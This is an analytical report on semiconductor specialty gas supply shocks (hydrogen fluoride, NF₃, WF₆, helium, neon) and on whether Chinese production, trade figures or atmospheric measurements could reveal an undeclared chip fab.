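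Jackson told ChinaTalk that a fab may hold only enough hydrogen fluoride for the next month. But Korean companies such as Soulbrain already purified the acid, and within about three months chipmakers were using more of this Korean acid in the less demanding steps. The dry gas took longer to replace. SK Materials began mass production in June 2020, with a capacity of only 15 tonnes a year. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, its share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen to about 8%.

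Customs data are also too coarse to reveal a quantity as small as 15 tonnes of dry gas. Exports of 3,000 tonnes a month come to 36,000 tonnes a year, several times Jackson's figure for the whole chip industry. He may have counted only the purest grades, while the customs category also includes diluted acid and acid for display factories.

### The Shibukawa fire, 2025

Jackson recalled that an NF₃ plant in Japan blew up in 2024, with little effect on chipmakers. He almost certainly meant the fire at the Shibukawa plant of Kanto Denka Kogyo, a maker of fluorinated gases, but gave the wrong year. Global Semi Research dates the fire to August 2025, and the company's accounts support that date. Quartr's *Kanto Denka Kogyo (4047) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) places the loss from the disaster in a half-year with sales of ¥30.8 billion, and the company's own slides, *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), give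 the same sales figure for April to September 2025.

The fire killed one person and nearly wiped out Kanto Denka's profit for that half-year. The company's NF₃ sales fell over the full year because it had less gas to sell. Its total specialty gas sales still grew that year, which the company attributes partly to chipmakers running their fabs harder.

Chinese producers had plenty of NF₃ to offer instead. According to Jackson, China's own industry needs about 8,000 tonnes a year, and a single Chinese producer makes 55,000. The second figure is hard to believe as actual output, because at the reference fab's rate of 25 tonnes for 8,500 square metres of silicon, all the world's chipmakers would use only about 24,000 tonnes a year. The 55,000 tonnes may be the plant's capacity or an exaggeration, but even a third of that would leave about 10,000 tonnes to export.

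How easily fabs made this switch depended on which country lost production. Jackson says Taiwan now relies entirely on Chinese NF₃ and that its fabs would shut down if Beijing restricted exports. This may overstate Taiwan's dependence, but fabs could not replace a large Chinese supply as easily as they replaced the output of one Japanese plant.

### From Chinese tungsten to Japanese gas

The WF₆ shortage began two steps before the fab. Producers make the gas from high-purity tungsten powder, which accounts for 60% to 70% of its production cost. China has more than 80% of the world's tungsten supply, and Japan has no commercial mine. The supply tightened in stages:

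1. In February 2025, China began to require export licences for several tungsten products, including ammonium paratungstate, tungsten oxide and tungsten carbide.
2. In January 2026, it banned exports of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and to anyone else who might strengthen Japan's armed forces.
3. From February to April 2026, Chinese customs recorded no exports of high-purity tungsten powder to Japan, according to Huxiu's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.
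4. In April, the Korean press reported that Japan's two WF₆ producers, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, had warned customers of possible interruptions.

The restrictions were political and unrelated to chipmakers' demand for WF₆. In *Targeted cut*, Heinlein (2026) traces them to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister in November 2025, and notes that tungsten supplies to South Korea continued.

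Japan still received some Chinese tungsten. Ma, in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, cites a Nikkei finding that April imports were half the 2025 monthly average. This can be consistent with the halt in powder shipments, since Japan could have received other tungsten products.

Global Semi Research puts Kanto Denka's capacity at about 1,200 tonnes of WF₆ a year and Central Glass's at about 1,000. Tungsten makes up 62% of the gas by mass, so running both plants at full capacity would take about 113 tonnes of tungsten a month. Over three months without Chinese powder, the plants would have needed about 340 tonnes from stocks, recycling or other countries.

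Most reports say the two companies account for a quarter of world supply. This is right if their 2,200 tonnes are compared with world output, which TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200%* (2026) estimates at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes. The share is 18% if they are compared with world capacity, which Global Semi Research puts at 12,000 tonnes. A third Japanese producer, Mitsui Chemicals, had already left the market in February 2026.

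### WF₆ prices and customs figures

How much the price has risen depends on the grade and the starting date. In June 2026, Chinese sellers quoted about RMB 1,700 ($250) per kilogram for gas of 99.999% purity, a little over three times the price a year earlier. Gas of 99.9999% purity cost RMB 2,200 to 3,000, nearly three times the price in early April. Two Korean producers, SK Specialty and Foosung, announced increases of 70% to 90%. Global Semi Research reports that the price has risen fivefold since January from about RMB 1,000 per kilogram, which would put it at about RMB 5,000. But in Huxiu's account, even the purest grade cost no more than RMB 3,600 on long-term contracts.

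TrendForce repeats a more misleading figure from Chinese customs data, a 204% rise in the average price of WF₆ from March to April 2026. The April price, $149.79 per kilogram, was only 28% higher than a year earlier. The March price must therefore have been about $49, less than half the April 2025 price, so most of the rise reversed an unusually cheap month.

Monthly average prices vary this much because the volumes are small. China exported only about 64 tonnes of WF₆ in January and February 2026, 38.9% less than a year earlier, according to SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026). Taiwan received about 30 tonnes, Malaysia about 20, and Japan about 6, all of it in January. A single large order could change the average price or the ranking of destinations.

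The Malaysian figure would interest anyone looking for undeclared fabs. At the world average of 84 grams per wafer, 20 tonnes in two months would supply about 120,000 wafers a month, yet Malaysia is much better known for packaging finished chips than for making wafers. Distributors there may simply have been forwarding gas to the large memory fabs in neighbouring Singapore. Customs data cannot confirm this, because they show where a shipment was sent but not who used it.

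### Did the Japanese plants close?

By June 2026, several publications were reporting that Kanto Denka and Central Glass would permanently stop making WF₆ on 1 July. Huxiu traced the story to a Korean report, which said only that Japanese suppliers were preparing to cut output in the second half of the year and had warned of possible interruptions. English-language trade sites turned this into a permanent halt, and Chinese social media users then added a date for the last shipment.

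Global Semi Research and Heinlein both repeated the closure as fact, but Kanto Denka contradicted it. The company said in June that it could still buy tungsten, including recycled material and supplies from other countries, and that it did not expect to become unable to produce. Its results presentation of 25 May also suggests that production would continue. Kanto Denka forecast that its specialty gas sales would rise from ¥42.9 billion to ¥65.5 billion in the year to March 2027, with more than half of those sales after September. It also listed tungsten as a growing cost after September, which would make little sense if it were about to stop using the metal. The forecast does not give WF₆ sales separately, so it does not rule out a partial cut in production.

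Kanto Denka could also avoid the shortage of tungsten powder by making WF₆ in China and importing it to Japan, as long as Beijing allowed the exports. Its factory in Xuancheng, which makes WF₆ and other gases, had begun selling to Japan by May. The company expected the factory's sales to grow tenfold in a year, to about ¥4 billion.

The July halt at Central Glass is less certain. On 21 July, 快科技's *日本半导体大厂受中国制裁停产重要材料* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, still described it as a rumour. In the same article, TSMC, a Central Glass customer and the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said it expected no effect on its operations and had several sources of supply.

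Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) reported on 13 July, in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, that WF₆ was still available after 1 July. They warned that approving a new supplier takes 18 to 24 months. If a quarter of the world's supply had vanished on 1 July, fabs that depended on it could not have approved a new source before 2028, or late 2027 if they had begun with the first warnings. They would have had to get the gas from suppliers they already used. Some could have, because TSMC, Micron and SK hynix were already customers of Peric Special Gases, a leading Chinese producer. But the lack of any reported stoppage also suggests that the Japanese plants lost much less output than the headlines indicated.

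The market stayed tight into the autumn. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) reported in late July that Peric had moved to market-based pricing. In September, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) described soaring tungsten prices and surging demand from new memory fabs in South Korea, the United States and China. Peric has a capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year and expects to add 1,000 in 2027. Until then, WF₆ will probably remain expensive but obtainable.

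Molybdenum is unlikely to do much to ease the shortage before then. SK hynix announced in June that its 375-layer flash memory would use the metal in place of some tungsten. Huxiu estimates worldwide molybdenum use for this purpose at about 30 tonnes in 2027, compared with annual WF₆ demand of 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes.

### How much WF₆ each chipmaker needs

Chipmakers rarely publish how much tungsten hexafluoride they need, but some figures came out because of the shortage. Huxiu puts the 2026 requirement at 920 to 1,000 tonnes for Samsung, about 700 for SK hynix, about 500 for Micron and 900 to 1,000 for TSMC. The first three make mostly memory chips, while TSMC makes logic chips, which should need far less tungsten per wafer.

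TSMC can process about 17 million 300-millimetre wafers a year, so 950 tonnes would be about 56 grams per wafer. The earlier estimate for a logic wafer was 2.2 grams, enough to deposit half a micrometre of tungsten. At the same efficiency, 56 grams would deposit nearly 13 micrometres, which is implausibly thick for a logic chip. Either TSMC's process wastes most of the gas or the published requirement is too high. Huxiu does not give a source for the figure.

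The difference matters for detecting diversion. At 56 grams per wafer, the reference fab would need 6.7 tonnes of WF₆ a year instead of 260 kilograms. A declared memory fab that normally uses 100 tonnes a year would have to order nearly 7% more to supply the reference fab, which inspectors might notice. The true figure is probably between the two, and a few measurements at declared logic fabs would determine it.

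The price would not deter either kind of buyer. At RMB 3,000 per kilogram, the gas needed for a logic wafer would cost between $1 and $25, as small a share of the finished wafer's value as neon was at its peak price.

### Helium after the loss of Qatar

Helium comes mainly from natural gas processing, and fabs use it mostly for cooling. QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas in March 2026, after attacks on its Ras Laffan facilities during the Iran war. This shut three helium plants and removed about 30% of world supply, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports by sea. Jackson put Ras Laffan's share of world capacity at 15%, but the higher figure fits better with Qatar's usual rank as the second-largest producer.

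Russia, another large producer, restricted its own exports in April. By 30 June, imported helium in China cost RMB 189 (about $28) per cubic metre, 130.5% more than on 28 February, according to the Chinese price service SunSirs. The price of helium produced in China had risen by 145.4%. Customers in Japan saw smaller increases. *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the new prices applied to all the company's helium products in Japan from July. Contracts and long relationships probably softened the rise for regular buyers, as they had for Korean buyers of neon in early 2022.

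Taiwan looked the most exposed of the large buyers. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. The main trade route then changed in about four months, and by mid-July 2026 Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and other noble gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

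There is little sign that chip production suffered. SK hynix said in March that it had enough inventory and varied suppliers, and that there was almost no chance of an effect. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of world supply was still cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American chipmaker, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Hayes does not monitor the industry, and companies have reasons to sound confident, so output could still have fallen slightly.

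Buyers other than chipmakers probably bore most of the helium shortage. Chipmaking uses perhaps a fifth of the world's helium, so the 70% of supply that remained was more than three times what fabs needed, and fabs could outbid balloon sellers and many laboratories.

Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon could do the same job as helium. The main obstacle is quantity, because the world produces around 180 million cubic metres of helium a year and well under 1 million of neon. Neon is also more expensive, though by much less than the factor of 10,000 that Chan suggested was possible. Korean importers paid about $46 per cubic metre for it in early 2023 and about $2,500 at the 2022 peak, between two and 100 times the Chinese helium price. If fabs tried to replace even a little of their helium with neon, their neon purchases would rise sharply with no change in lithography.

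### What China's helium ban covered

China banned helium exports on 10 July 2026, with immediate effect. The ban was limited to a single customs code, 2804290010, which covers helium but not neon, krypton or xenon. It applied to every company in China, as Global Trade Alert's *China* records, and had no end date.

The helium ban had a different legal basis from the tungsten controls. CISTEC's *中国によるヘリウムの臨時輸出禁止措置について* (2026), a note by a Japanese centre for export control, explains that China's foreign trade law allows temporary bans on goods outside the regular licensing list, including for domestic shortage. Asked about the ban on 16 July, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) said that the country was a major importer and had acted to protect its own supply, and promised to adjust the policy as supply changed.

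That explanation is credible because China imports more than 85% of its helium, according to *Helium squeeze* (Nurmamat, 2026). The ban could have kept only a little Chinese-produced gas off the world market, though it also stopped traders from reselling imports at a profit. On 23 October, when the United States declared helium a critical material, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026) still counted Russian and Chinese export curbs among the causes of the shortage.

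The US government had less power to intervene than in earlier decades because it completed the sale of its federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Helium's new designation as a critical material offers producers more federal finance, which may eventually add supply but will do little to help fabs this winter.

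### Why NF₃ was easier to reroute

Jackson told ChinaTalk that the difference was mainly due to packaging. NF₃ travels in ordinary steel cylinders that cost about $50 each, and millions of them are in circulation. The gas does not leak out in transit, so a new supplier can fill cylinders and put them on a ship.

Helium crosses oceans as a liquid at −269°C, in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each. Some heat always gets in and boils a little of the liquid, which raises the pressure until the container has to start releasing gas after about 45 days. Filling, sea transport, customs and delivery all have to fit within that time.

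The number of containers also limits how much helium suppliers can move:

deliveries per day = number of containers ÷ days per round trip

A fleet of 90 helium containers on a 60-day round trip makes 45 deliveries a month. If a longer route takes 90 days, the fleet makes only 30, even if the new source has plenty of helium. Any containers stranded behind the Strait of Hormuz reduce deliveries further.

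Shipping helium as compressed gas would avoid the boiling, but the cylinders are too heavy. One container of liquid helium carries the equivalent of roughly 27,000 cubic metres of gas, enough to fill about 4,500 cylinders. At 60 kilograms each when empty, the cylinders would weigh 270 tonnes and hold less than 5 tonnes of helium.

Spare production probably mattered as much as packaging. NF₃ makers had a large surplus when the Shibukawa plant burned, whereas the helium market was close to balance before the war. WF₆, like NF₃, is shipped in steel cylinders but still became scarce in 2026, which suggests that cheap containers do little to prevent a shortage when producers have no extra gas.

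### The episodes compared

| Episode | Supply lost | Prices and trade | Chip output | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Up to 42% of Korean imports by value | Japanese exports to Korea fell from about 3,000 tonnes a month to zero | No stoppage known | About three months for some steps, a year for dry gas |
| NF₃, 2025 | One production line at Shibukawa | Kanto Denka sold less NF₃; other suppliers filled the gap | Fabs ran harder over the year | Fast, according to Jackson |
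| WF₆, 2026 | At most 18–28% of world supply, probably much less | Chinese prices about tripled in a year | No stoppage known | 18–24 months for a new supplier, less for an approved one |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | Chinese prices more than doubled in four months | No stoppage known | About four months for the main route |

### Which flows follow the buyer

In every row, trade with one supplier changed far more than chip production did. Imports from a single country depend on three quantities:

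imports from country A = A's share of purchases × (gas used + increase in stock)

In a calm year, a supplier country's share of purchases and the buyer's stock change slowly, so imports from that country track use fairly well. But in August 2019, Japan's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride purchases fell to zero while use hardly changed. An analyst therefore needs data on purchases from all sources, including domestic ones, to infer much about the buyer.

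NF₃ comes closest to meeting that condition. Supply is plentiful, so a fab can buy it as needed and has little reason to build up a stock. The fab's total NF₃ purchases should therefore follow its chamber cleaning from quarter to quarter. Deliveries from a single producer, however, may fall because of a fire at its plant rather than a change in cleaning.

WF₆ purchases were probably a fair guide to tungsten deposition until 2025. In 2026, prices, Chinese licences and rumours of closure gave every buyer a reason to hoard. A logic fab might need so little WF₆ that a few cylinders would last a year. An earlier year would therefore be a better baseline for an inspector estimating a fab's normal use.

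Changes in helium flows mostly reflect politics and accidents in the countries that produce the gas. Hospitals, laboratories and rocket makers also buy helium, so a delivery is weak evidence of a fab. Helium has one advantage over neon as an indicator, in that a state cannot easily produce its own. If chipmaking takes a fifth of world supply, the reference fab would use about 38,000 cubic metres of helium a year. Air contains only about 5 parts per million of helium, so extracting that much would require more than 7 billion cubic metres of air. About six large steelworks air separation units take in that much air in a year. An undeclared fab in a country without suitable gas fields would have to import its helium, but it would need only one or two containers a year.

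## China's gas production and what trade figures miss

A fab in China can buy its neon, NF₃ and WF₆ from Chinese producers, and those deliveries never pass through customs. A country's imports of a gas depend on four other quantities:

imports = gas used + increase in stock + exports − domestic output

If domestic producers have spare capacity when a new fab opens, they raise output and imports stay the same. Domestic production figures could show the increase, but China's are much too rough to show the effect of a single fab.

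### Rare gases from steelworks

China's potential supply of neon is enormous because its steel industry is. TechNode's *A brief look at China's rare gas market* (2022) puts Chinese steel output in 2020 at 1.06 billion tonnes, about 15 times Russia's. If making a tonne of steel takes about 70 kilograms of oxygen, the neon passing through the steelworks' air separation units can be estimated from the Joint Research Centre's figures for a single unit:

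- 1.06 billion tonnes of steel × 70 kg ≈ 74 million tonnes of oxygen
- 64 m³ of neon for every 1,000 tonnes of oxygen
- 74,000 × 64 m³ ≈ 4.7 million m³ of neon a year

That is about seven times the 635,000 cubic metres that Techcet's estimate implies for the world's chipmakers in 2021. DeCarlo and Goodman explain that most of this neon goes back into the air because only the largest units have the equipment to capture it. China added significant capacity in the decade before 2022. In February 2022, Ren Lu, an industrial gas expert, told the state newspaper Global Times that the country could now purify rare gases itself.

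No public total for Chinese neon production seems to exist, but Korean customs data allow a rough estimate. South Korea needed about 137,500 cubic metres a year and bought 60% of its imports from China in 2021, which is about 82,500 cubic metres. China has perhaps a quarter of the world's wafer capacity, so its own fabs would have used around 160,000 cubic metres. If Chinese producers met all of this domestic demand as well as supplying South Korea, they made at least 240,000 cubic metres.

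They could also deliver much more at short notice. Korea's record purchase of 17.1 tonnes in May 2022 was about 20,000 cubic metres, nearly three times the monthly average for 2021. Some of the extra 13,000 cubic metres probably came from stocks.

Neon would be hard to track in trade figures even if more of it crossed borders. The international customs code 2804.29 covers neon, krypton and xenon together, and some shipments are mixtures or crude gas. Tang (2025) reports in *China's Zhongtai to Supply USD7 Million in Rare Gases* that the Chinese company Zhongtai would send raw neon, krypton, xenon and helium to its joint venture with POSCO in South Korea. The contract was worth up to 50 million yuan ($7 million) in 2025, but that total does not show how much of the gas was neon.

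### Fluorine from Chinese ore

NF₃ and WF₆ begin with fluorspar, a mineral made of calcium fluoride. Jackson told ChinaTalk that China controls 70% of the world's supply. The usual Chinese route has three steps:

1. Producers heat fluorspar with sulphuric acid to make hydrogen fluoride: CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄.
2. They combine the hydrogen fluoride with ammonia to form a molten salt and pass an electric current through it. NF₃ forms at one electrode and hydrogen at the other.
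3. To make WF₆, they react some of the NF₃ with tungsten powder: W + 2NF₃ → WF₆ + N₂.

A producer in China could supply both gases using only domestic raw materials. One fab also needs very small amounts of these materials. The reference fab's 25 tonnes of NF₃ a year contain 20 tonnes of fluorine, the amount in 41 tonnes of fluorspar. *Current status and prospects of fluorinated electronic special gases* (Wu and Cui, 2025) gives the ratio of the main reaction to side reactions in the second step as about 60 to 35. Allowing for that loss, the fab would need about 70 tonnes of fluorspar a year, or three lorryloads.

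China imports some fluorspar. Fastmarkets' *Fluorspar supply tightness to ease in China* describes years of insufficient domestic supply and record prices, with growing demand from battery makers adding to the pressure. New mines and African imports were expected to ease the shortage in 2025. Such a shortage matters to an industry that buys ore in large volumes, but it would be very unlikely to stop a state from obtaining 70 tonnes.

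Electricity is a large part of the cost of NF₃. According to Wu and Cui, who work for Chinese chemical companies, producers have moved much of their capacity to regions with cheap power and less environmental pressure, such as Inner Mongolia and Sichuan. The gas may then travel more than 1,000 kilometres to a coastal fab without crossing a border, so it would not appear in trade figures.

### State money and competing provinces

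Peric Special Gases (中船特气) is China's largest producer of these gases. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), traces the company to the 718 Institute, a research body of the state shipbuilding group, which still controls Peric. The institute made NF₃ of 99.9% purity in 2002 and chip-grade WF₆ in 2007. Jackson overlooks this early work in saying that China had no NF₃ capability when the Big Fund, the state's chip investment programme, began around 2014, although 99.9% purity was far too low for a modern fab.

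The Big Fund changed the scale of the industry. Jackson puts total investment at about $120 billion, spread across chipmakers and their suppliers. Regional governments managed much of it, and several provinces built plants for the same gases at the same time. Jackson says that if they needed 10,000 units, they would build capacity for 25,000.

The list of NF₃ producers fits his account. Wu and Cui expected Peric to have 18,750 tonnes of annual capacity in Hebei and Inner Mongolia by 2025, Nanda Optoelectronic 11,800 in Inner Mongolia, and Haohua 8,000 in Sichuan. By December 2025 the research institute 深企投产业研究院 was warning of overcapacity in the title of its industry report, *电子特气国产提升空间广阔，产能过剩风险显现* (2025).

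Peric still receives state support. The Big Fund's second phase owns shares in the company, which received 125 million yuan ($17 million) in government subsidies in 2025, equal to more than a third of its net profit. With such owners, Peric could probably supply an undeclared fab at a loss if the government asked it to. Its published accounts might not show the sale, because it already has permission to withhold some customer information as commercial secrets.

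### Checking Jackson's NF₃ figures

No Chinese company is near the 55,000 tonnes of NF₃ a year that Jackson attributed to a single producer. Peric says its capacity of 18,500 tonnes is the largest in the country. Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025) gives a national total of 47,000 tonnes. Jackson's figure is therefore more likely to be the capacity of the whole country, which could have reached 55,000 tonnes by his 2026 interview.

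Output is well below capacity. Wu and Cui expected China to produce about 30,000 tonnes in 2025. Peric sold about 10,600 tonnes that year, or 57% of its year-end capacity, though some of that capacity was new. China Post Securities, a stockbroker, reports in *六氟化钨持续紧俏，三氟甲磺酸需求向好* (2026) that Peric adjusts production across its two sites according to demand and cost.

The production and export figures also allow a check on the 8,000 tonnes that Jackson gave for Chinese demand:

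- output in 2025: about 30,000 tonnes
- exports: 552 tonnes in September 2025, the highest month in five years according to Mysteel, so probably no more than 6,600 tonnes over the year
- left for Chinese buyers: at least 23,400 tonnes, including any additions to stock

This is about three times Jackson's figure. He may have meant chip fabs alone, since display and solar factories also use NF₃. If chipmakers worldwide used NF₃ at the reference fab's rate, 8,000 tonnes would be a third of their total, which is slightly high but plausible for China.

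Wu and Cui's projection of Chinese demand for 2025 is probably too high. They put demand at 16,000 tonnes in 2021 and projected 37,000 for 2025 by assuming that it would keep growing by 23.2% a year, as it had from 2019 to 2021. To use 37,000 tonnes, China would have had to import nearly 14,000 while about 17,000 tonnes of its capacity stood idle. Some imports are likely, because Wu and Cui report that Chinese producers had only recently begun to supply more than half of the domestic market for NF₃ and SF₆, but 14,000 tonnes seems too much. A reasonable working figure for national use is 25,000 tonnes, though it could easily be wrong by several thousand.

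### Tungsten hexafluoride

The figures for WF₆ are even less certain. Wu and Cui list 3,030 tonnes of annual capacity at Chinese companies in 2023, and another 720 at a Korean-owned plant in Nantong. They attribute 2,230 tonnes of the Chinese companies' capacity to Peric, but Peric reported 2,000 at the end of 2025. The 230-tonne difference would supply the reference fab for more than 30 years, even at the higher estimate of 6.7 tonnes a year.

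Peric sold about 1,330 tonnes of WF₆ in 2025, which left some 670 tonnes of its capacity unused. Chinese customs recorded only 64 tonnes of exports in January and February 2026, a rate of less than 400 tonnes a year.

Wu and Cui put Chinese demand at 1,100 tonnes in 2021 and projected 4,500 tonnes for 2025, again by extending a high growth rate. That is more than all the plants in China could make together, but imports would have covered part of it, since Chinese-made gas had only about half of the domestic market in 2023. If the other producers ran at two-thirds of capacity, as Peric did, China made about 2,500 tonnes. Actual use was probably between 2,000 and 4,500 tonnes, and 3,000 is a rough middle value.

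China depends more on imports for C₄F₆, which is used to etch narrow, deep holes. Peric supplies it only in small batches and says Chinese producers have a low share of the market. An undeclared fab with advanced processes might therefore have to import C₄F₆ for a few more years, though it could also buy from Chinese plants. Wu and Cui put those plants' capacity at 335 tonnes in 2022, but their table lists Peric under two short forms of its name, so the total may count some capacity twice.

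### Which Chinese laser gases have approval

The need for a laser maker's approval once gave fabs a reason to buy gas from foreign suppliers, but that reason is now weaker. The Chinese company Peric reports that in 2025 ASML's subsidiary Cymer added Peric's mixture of argon, xenon and neon to its list of qualified gases. Gigaphoton certified the same type of mixture, used in argon fluoride lasers, and a krypton-neon mixture for krypton fluoride lasers. Other Chinese companies may also have such approvals.

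None of the approved mixtures contains fluorine. Peric also makes the fluorine mixtures that lasers need, but it mentions no approval for them. A Chinese fab that wanted only approved gas might still have to import its fluorine mixtures, unless another Chinese company has obtained approval. For the reference fab, these imports would be 30,000 to 60,000 litres a year, or 5 to 10 bottles.

Approval matters mainly to commercial fabs, which want the laser maker's support if something goes wrong. An undeclared fab could test Chinese gas itself and accept the risk. If it used Chinese-built lasers, it would not need approval from Cymer or Gigaphoton.

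### The reference fab in national totals

The table compares the reference fab's purchases with Chinese use and spare supply. For NF₃ and WF₆, spare supply is unused annual capacity, though the WF₆ figure covers only Peric. For neon, it is the extra 13,000 cubic metres that China sent to Korea in May 2022.

| Gas | Reference fab, per year | Chinese use, per year | Fab's share of use | Fab's share of spare supply |
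|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 300–600 m³ | about 160,000 m³ | 0.2–0.4% | 2–5% |
| NF₃ | 25 tonnes | about 25,000 tonnes | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| WF₆ | 0.26–6.7 tonnes | about 3,000 tonnes | 0.01–0.2% | 0.04–1% |

Detecting a single fab would require knowing national NF₃ use to within 0.1%, and the published figures are far less accurate than that. For 2023, Wu and Cui give Chinese capacity as 21,000 tonnes, while *中国三氟化氮行业现状深度研究与投资前景预测报告* (2025), from the market research firm 观研报告网, gives 25,000. The 4,000-tonne difference equals the consumption of 160 reference fabs. Wu and Cui's company figures for 2025 add up to 48,550 tonnes, which is 2,250 more than the total they state.

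Looking for a sudden change in the totals would not help much, because they already change quickly. China added about 11,500 tonnes of NF₃ capacity in the year to November 2025. Peric's sales alone grew by about 1,200 tonnes in 2025, enough for 50 reference fabs. Monthly exports rose from about 354 tonnes in September 2024 to 552 in September 2025, and the difference would supply the reference fab for almost eight years.

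The size of programme that national figures could reveal depends on their error:

smallest visible programme = error × national use ÷ use per reference fab

Even if an analyst knew national use to within 10%, which is optimistic given the disagreements above, an undeclared programme would need about 100 reference fabs (a million wafers a month) to show in the NF₃ figures. Neon would be a better guide because few other industries use much of it, but the programme would still need 27 to 53 fabs, or 270 to 530 if they recycled 90% of their neon. For WF₆, the threshold is at least 45 fabs.

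Twenty-seven reference fabs could make about 65 million AI processors a year, more than three times the number of frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count in the whole world. The chips they count are faster, but the comparison still shows that a warning based on national totals would come very late. If the error fell to 1%, neon data could reveal a programme of three to five fabs that do not recycle neon, and NF₃ data could reveal a programme of ten fabs. That accuracy would require audited reports from every producer and large buyer, and China publishes no such reports.

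### Helium as a partial exception

Helium is the one important gas that China mostly has to import. Jackson told ChinaTalk that this is because Chinese natural gas contains very little helium and the plants that could extract it are spread over a couple of hundred small sites. He considers this the biggest weakness in China's chip supply chain, but expects the country to fix it in time.

China has been trying to produce more of its own helium. IntelliNews' *Helium was China's rare earth metals Achilles' heel* describes state-backed projects in several provinces, including a Sinopec plant in Xinjiang that has produced about 200,000 cubic metres a year since 2022. It puts national capacity at 700,000 to 800,000 cubic metres by the end of 2023. After the loss of Qatari supply in 2026, the government began work on a strategic stock, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve*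 (2026).

China produces little helium relative to its needs, but the Xinjiang plant alone could supply five reference fabs at the earlier estimate of 38,000 cubic metres a year. A state that used its own helium for an undeclared fab would have to import more for its other users, so the fab would still raise total imports indirectly.

That effect would be hard to see. If chipmaking uses a fifth of the world's 180 million cubic metres of helium and China has a quarter of wafer capacity, its declared fabs use about 9 million cubic metres a year. The reference fab would add 0.4% to that, and a smaller percentage to total Chinese use, which includes many other buyers. *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026) lists space launches and medical imaging as growing sources of demand. A conventional hospital scanner holds about 1,500 litres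 of liquid helium, so filling 35 new scanners would take about as much helium as running the reference fab for a year.

The reserve would make imports even less informative. A stock large enough to supply China's declared fabs for one month would hold about 750,000 cubic metres, enough to supply the reference fab for 20 years. Imports would rise while the government filled the reserve, for reasons unrelated to current chip production. Once it was full, the operators of an undeclared fab could draw on it without importing anything.

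### States that must import every gas

Trade figures would be far more useful for a country with no chip industry and no specialty gas producers. Its normal imports of WF₆ would be close to zero, so even a few hundred kilograms would stand out. The exporting country would also have a record of the sale, which the buyer's government could not alter. Inspectors could compare the two countries' figures and ask about any shipment that appeared in only one.

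The first order would be easiest to notice if the exporting country reported the gas separately. International customs codes group NF₃ and WF₆ with other halogen compounds, but some countries divide the groups further. Chinese customs publishes WF₆ exports by destination, so a country that had never bought the gas would appear as a new entry even if its order were small. The entry would not prove that the country had a fab, because the buyer might be a distributor, as in the Malaysian case.

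NF₃ would be a weaker clue even in such a country, because a new solar or display factory could need just as much. Neon would be an even weaker clue, because one lorryload could last many years and the state might label it as meant for another use.

Few countries with the skills to build a fab depend entirely on imported gases. The European Union bought about half of its imported rare gases from Russia and Ukraine in 2021, according to the Joint Research Centre, but it also has sizeable production of its own. Jackson says Taiwan and South Korea will always have to import their helium and almost every other chemical their fabs need. This is more accurate for Taiwan than for South Korea, which makes its own WF₆ and some of its neon.

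An additional fab would be hard to find in Taiwan, even though Taiwan depends on imports. TSMC can process about 17 million wafers a year, which would take 3,400 tonnes of NF₃ at the reference fab's rate. One more reference fab would use 25 tonnes, adding only 0.7%. The size of the declared industry therefore matters as much as the source of the gas. If inspectors can account for imports to within 5%, they can detect one additional reference fab only in a country whose declared fabs start fewer than 200,000 wafers a month, and that limit rises to a million if they can account for imports to within 1%.

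A state without any fabs could open a declared one first, which would give it a legitimate reason to import every gas on the list. An undeclared fab of the same size would then double the state's gas purchases rather than start them from zero. The increase would still be obvious to inspectors who knew how much gas the declared fab used. To hide it, the state could overstate the declared fab's consumption from the start.

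## Measuring fluorinated gases in the air

A fab that buys its gases from domestic producers may not appear in trade figures, but some of its NF₃ and CF₄ still escapes through the exhaust. Atmospheric scientists measure these gases in the air and use the measurements to estimate how much each country emits. These top-down estimates don't depend on government or company reports, and they have revealed large gaps in official inventories, but their margins of error are more than a hundred times the estimated emissions of one fab. Detecting a single fab would probably require collecting air within about 10 kilometres of it, and even then very good abatement could make its emissions undetectable.

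### How a station measures parts per trillion

Much of the data comes from the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network of measuring stations. Its instrument, called Medusa, works in three steps:

1. A pump draws about two litres of air through a trap cooled to around −165°C. Trace gases stick to the trap, while most of the nitrogen and oxygen passes through.
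2. The trap warms up and releases the gases into a long, thin tube. Each gas takes a different time to reach the far end.
3. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments and counts those with the right mass.

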